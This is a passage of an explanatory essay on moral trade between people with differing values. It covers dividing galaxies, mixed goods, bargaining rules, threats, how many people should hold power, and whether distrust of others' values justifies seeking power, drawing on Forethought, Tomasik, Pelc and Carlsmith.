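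### Dividing the galaxies

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each control half of all reachable resources, both have linear values, and each finds the other's ideal worthless. If each uses their half to build their own ideal, each gets half of the best they could have had, so both score the result at 0.5. But suppose they discover a kind of society that each of them values 80 per cent as much as their own ideal, given the same resources. If they use all the resources to build it, both score the result at 0.8.

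They can do even better if one of them is easily satisfied. If Daniel could get nearly everything he wants from 1 per cent of the resources, he could let Ruth have the rest. She would score the result at 0.99 and he would score it close to 1. He would probably want something in return for giving up the other 49 per cent, and Forethought suggests several things he might ask for. People may prefer different kinds of star system, or care more about nearby galaxies. Some may want their share sooner, or want to avoid the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense values build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing. Both groups then get almost everything they want.

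Compromise can also be better for both sides than fighting for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of it to prevent suffering. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and values victory at 100, each can expect 50. But the welfarists could agree to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Tomasik supposes that both sides would value this deal at 60.

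Both sides gain because each gives up what it minds losing least. Ruth and Daniel, with strictly linear values and no mixed good, can't gain this way. An even split gives each of them 0.5, the same as they would get on average by tossing a coin for the whole universe. Someone who thought the value of a happy brain rose with the square of its size would prefer the coin. Half of all matter would make a brain only a quarter as valuable as the biggest possible one, while an even chance of getting all the matter would be worth half as much as that brain on average.

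Tomasik expects the terms of a compromise to depend on each side's chance of winning a fight, however unfair that seems. If Ruth had a 90 per cent chance of taking everything and the fight itself would do no damage, she would have no selfish reason to accept less than a 90 per cent share. Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for cooperation that people accept only because it suits their separate purposes. Such an agreement might collapse as soon as one side became strong enough to win.

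People who want to bargain fairly still have to choose a rule for dividing the gains. The LessWrong post *Gains from trade* discusses two, which both start from what each party would have without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could have gained. These rules can lead to different deals, so Ruth and Daniel could agree to bargain but disagree about which rule to use.

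Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone leaves for other galaxies, because a message from the edge of our supercluster could take 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the reply would take as long again. Forethought notes that an early bargain might also satisfy many people with few resources, before they become so rich that their only unmet wants are linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last.

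### Goods that serve more than one view

A mixed good can help both people even if it serves one better than the other. Suppose a society gives Ruth 90 per cent of what her own ideal would give her for the same resources, but gives Daniel only 30 per cent. If it filled every galaxy, Daniel would be worse off than with an even split, which would give each of them 50 per cent. But if they put 62.5 per cent of the resources into this society and the rest into Daniel's ideal, each would get about 56 per cent of what they would get if their own ideal filled every galaxy. If two people have linear values and find each other's ideals worthless, a mixed good can help both of them whenever its two percentages add up to more than 100.

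Forethought suggests that hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Whether this would work for Ruth and Daniel depends on why his universe produces so little bliss. If he simply never tried to make its inhabitants blissful, he could probably make them much more so with little loss of understanding or love. But if any mind capable of understanding uses a thousand times as much energy as Ruth's simple minds for the same bliss, no society that Daniel valued could give her more than 0.1% of her ideal. The percentages of their ideals that Ruth and Daniel each achieved could then add up to at most 100.1. Forethought expects many linear views to have this problem, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific.

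People with similar views can be harder to reconcile than people with very different ones. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once, so they can only divide the worshippers between them. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so she and Annie could create a community that worships Annie's god and looks after its forests.

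Similar people don't always do worse, though. Maya, the hedonist who prefers ecstasy to serenity, may not be able to combine her ideal with Ruth's either. But if she thinks serenity is half as good as ecstasy, an even split is worth 0.75 as much to her as her ideal. Compromise between followers of rival gods is much harder because Annie sees no value at all in worship of the wrong god.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a mixed good can at most double what two people with linear values would get from an even split. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred people and a good that was nearly ideal for all of them. The essay argues that goods everyone values a little are more promising. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves. They don't care about anyone else's simulations, but they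 all value civilisations of happy people a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something a thousandth as good, which is a thousand times better than one galaxy of simulations.

The gain looks less impressive on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a person's own best future, which here would be a million galaxies of their own simulations. The agreement raises each person's score from 0.000001 to 0.001. In general, if N people see no value in each other's ideals, an equal division gives each of them a score of 1/N. A shared good that everyone values at a fraction m of their own ideal is better for all of them if m is more than 1/N. Ruth and Daniel would need a shared good worth more than 0.5 to each of them, but for 8 billion people almost any shared good would be an improvement, mostly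 because division would leave each of them with so little.

Each person would do even better by continuing to simulate themselves while everyone else created happy civilisations. A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would fail if one person refused. If it needed only 90 per cent of people to sign, many would hope to be among the 10 per cent who didn't have to. Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme can solve this problem and thinks taxes are more promising. No scheme would help people who had no values in common.

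### When separation isn't enough

Ruth and Daniel can divide the universe because each finds the other's ideal worthless rather than bad. Daniel loses the use of Ruth's galaxies but doesn't otherwise mind what happens there. If he values his own ideal universe at 1, and both Ruth's and extinction at 0, an even split is worth 0.5 to him, so he prefers it to extinction. If he valued Ruth's universe at −1, the split would be worth 0, no better than extinction, and at −9 it would be worth −4. Two people who find each other's ideals bad might therefore both prefer extinction to an even split.

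Pelc counts it as ordinary trade when a Jewish worker and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that both can keep their holy days, because neither minds that the other keeps different ones. But Pelc argues that moral views generally concern what other people do. Most people who think eating meat is wrong want everyone to stop, and living in a vegetarian town doesn't fully satisfy them. Similarly, the animal welfarists would still care about animals suffering in the deep ecologists' galaxies. The welfarists might persuade the ecologists to accept lifelike robots in place of some animals, as Tomasik suggests, but they would rather the ecologists shared their values.

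Trade also depends on people caring strongly about different things. Victoria and Paul could make a deal because each cared only mildly about what mattered most to the other. Pelc worries that political polarisation makes such pairs rarer, as opinions about separate issues merge into a single dispute between left and right. Some people hold values so sacred that an offer of money makes them less willing to compromise, although Tomasik notes that they may still give up one sacred value for another.

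A majority could also prevent trade by banning what a minority values. If most people were like Daniel and made it illegal to create minds that couldn't understand anything, Ruth would have no use for the distant galaxies, even if nobody else wanted them. The ban would make her ideal impossible, though its supporters would give up almost nothing by imposing it.

### Threats

Contact with other people can leave someone worse off than no contact at all. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. She could do this just to get the resources, without wanting the animals to suffer.

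Suppose Bob has linear values and controls half of all resources, so he values the future at 0.5. Alice then threatens to use 1 per cent of all resources to make animals suffer, which Bob considers 60 times as bad as his own best use of those resources would be good. If she carries out the threat, the future is worth 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1, to him. He would do better to hand over everything he has and accept a future worth 0. Either way, he loses at least 0.5.

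People with demanding consciences may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they have more to lose and are less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would solve many of the trust problems in moral trade. But unbreakable commitments would also make threats more believable. Forethought is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or whether it would last, and says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. There is little public research on threats, partly because writing about them might encourage people to make them.

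### Which views do well from trade

Forethought considers whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, one worth more than 0.5. Its conclusions depend on whether people's moral views are bounded or linear, whether those views weigh bad things heavily against good ones, and whether people ever carry out their threats.

| Kind of view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
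| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, totals goods and bads separately | Unlikely, and probably no better than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely without a good mixed use of resources | Unlikely without a good mixed use of resources |
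| Linear, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column seems too optimistic about people who add up goods and bads separately. Such a person could find even a single star system of misery unacceptable, and people who love wilderness might create far more animal suffering than that without threatening anyone. The person would have to find and buy out every such project.

When people with linear values split the galaxies, each gets less as more people compete for them. An even split gives Ruth and Daniel 0.5 each, but a hundred such people would get 0.01 each. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes most people are "easygoers", who want only the Milky Way or its neighbours to go well. It also assumes there are rare "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, and rare "rivals", who want the distant galaxies for something incompatible.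 The bodhisattvas and rivals share those galaxies between them.

When fewer people hold power, it is less likely that any of them is a bodhisattva. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and the people in power are chosen at random. With a single ruler, bodhisattvas would get 0.01 per cent of the distant galaxies on average. With 100 people in power they would get about 1 per cent, and with 10,000 about 43 per cent. As the number in power grows further, the average levels off at half.

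Having more people in power also raises the chance that one of them would destroy everything if they could. Weighing these effects, Forethought estimates that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million, though it suspects the true number is higher. These figures are little more than guesses, since its estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also models the people in power as a random sample, but a small group that seized power together would probably have much more similar values.

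### Whether distrust justifies seeking power

If Daniel comes to distrust other people's values in the way Carlsmith describes, he might conclude that he should seize as much power as he can.

But people with different values can also make each other better off. In the discussion thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one of Carlsmith's readers points out that population growth reduces everyone's share of power, yet few of us would be better off, even selfishly, if there were 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This argument is convincing while people create most of the wealth they share, but less so for a fixed number of galaxies, where each new claimant with linear values leaves less for the others.

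Forethought's argument against seeking power compares two possibilities. In one, nobody's values would converge on anyone else's. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. You might increase your share a hundredfold by seeking power throughout your life, which would raise the future's value to about a millionth.

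If values converge, many humans, aliens and AIs would come to share your reflective values. Suppose humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would achieve a tenth of its potential if it did. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add as much value as all that power-seeking, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person could raise it by more. So you can achieve more by acting as if values will converge, which means helping humanity survive and flourish instead of seeking power. MacAskill also expects to care less about distant galaxies if nobody's values converge, which gives him another reason to act this way.

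The comparison also depends on how likely each possibility is. If convergence had only a 1 per cent chance, you would have to raise the chance of survival by about one in 1,000 to match the expected gain from seeking power, and few people could do that.

Forethought admits that its argument doesn't apply to anyone who could increase their power enormously. If values didn't converge, a person with a one-in-1,000 chance of taking control of everything could expect to gain 0.001 of the value of their best future, a thousand times as much as the ordinary power-seeker. So the argument is weakest for the few people whose ambitions matter most to everyone else, and they would need other reasons to hold back, such as the wrongness of taking over. Someone who could get nearly everything they wanted from 1 per cent of the galaxies would have little reason to attempt a takeover.
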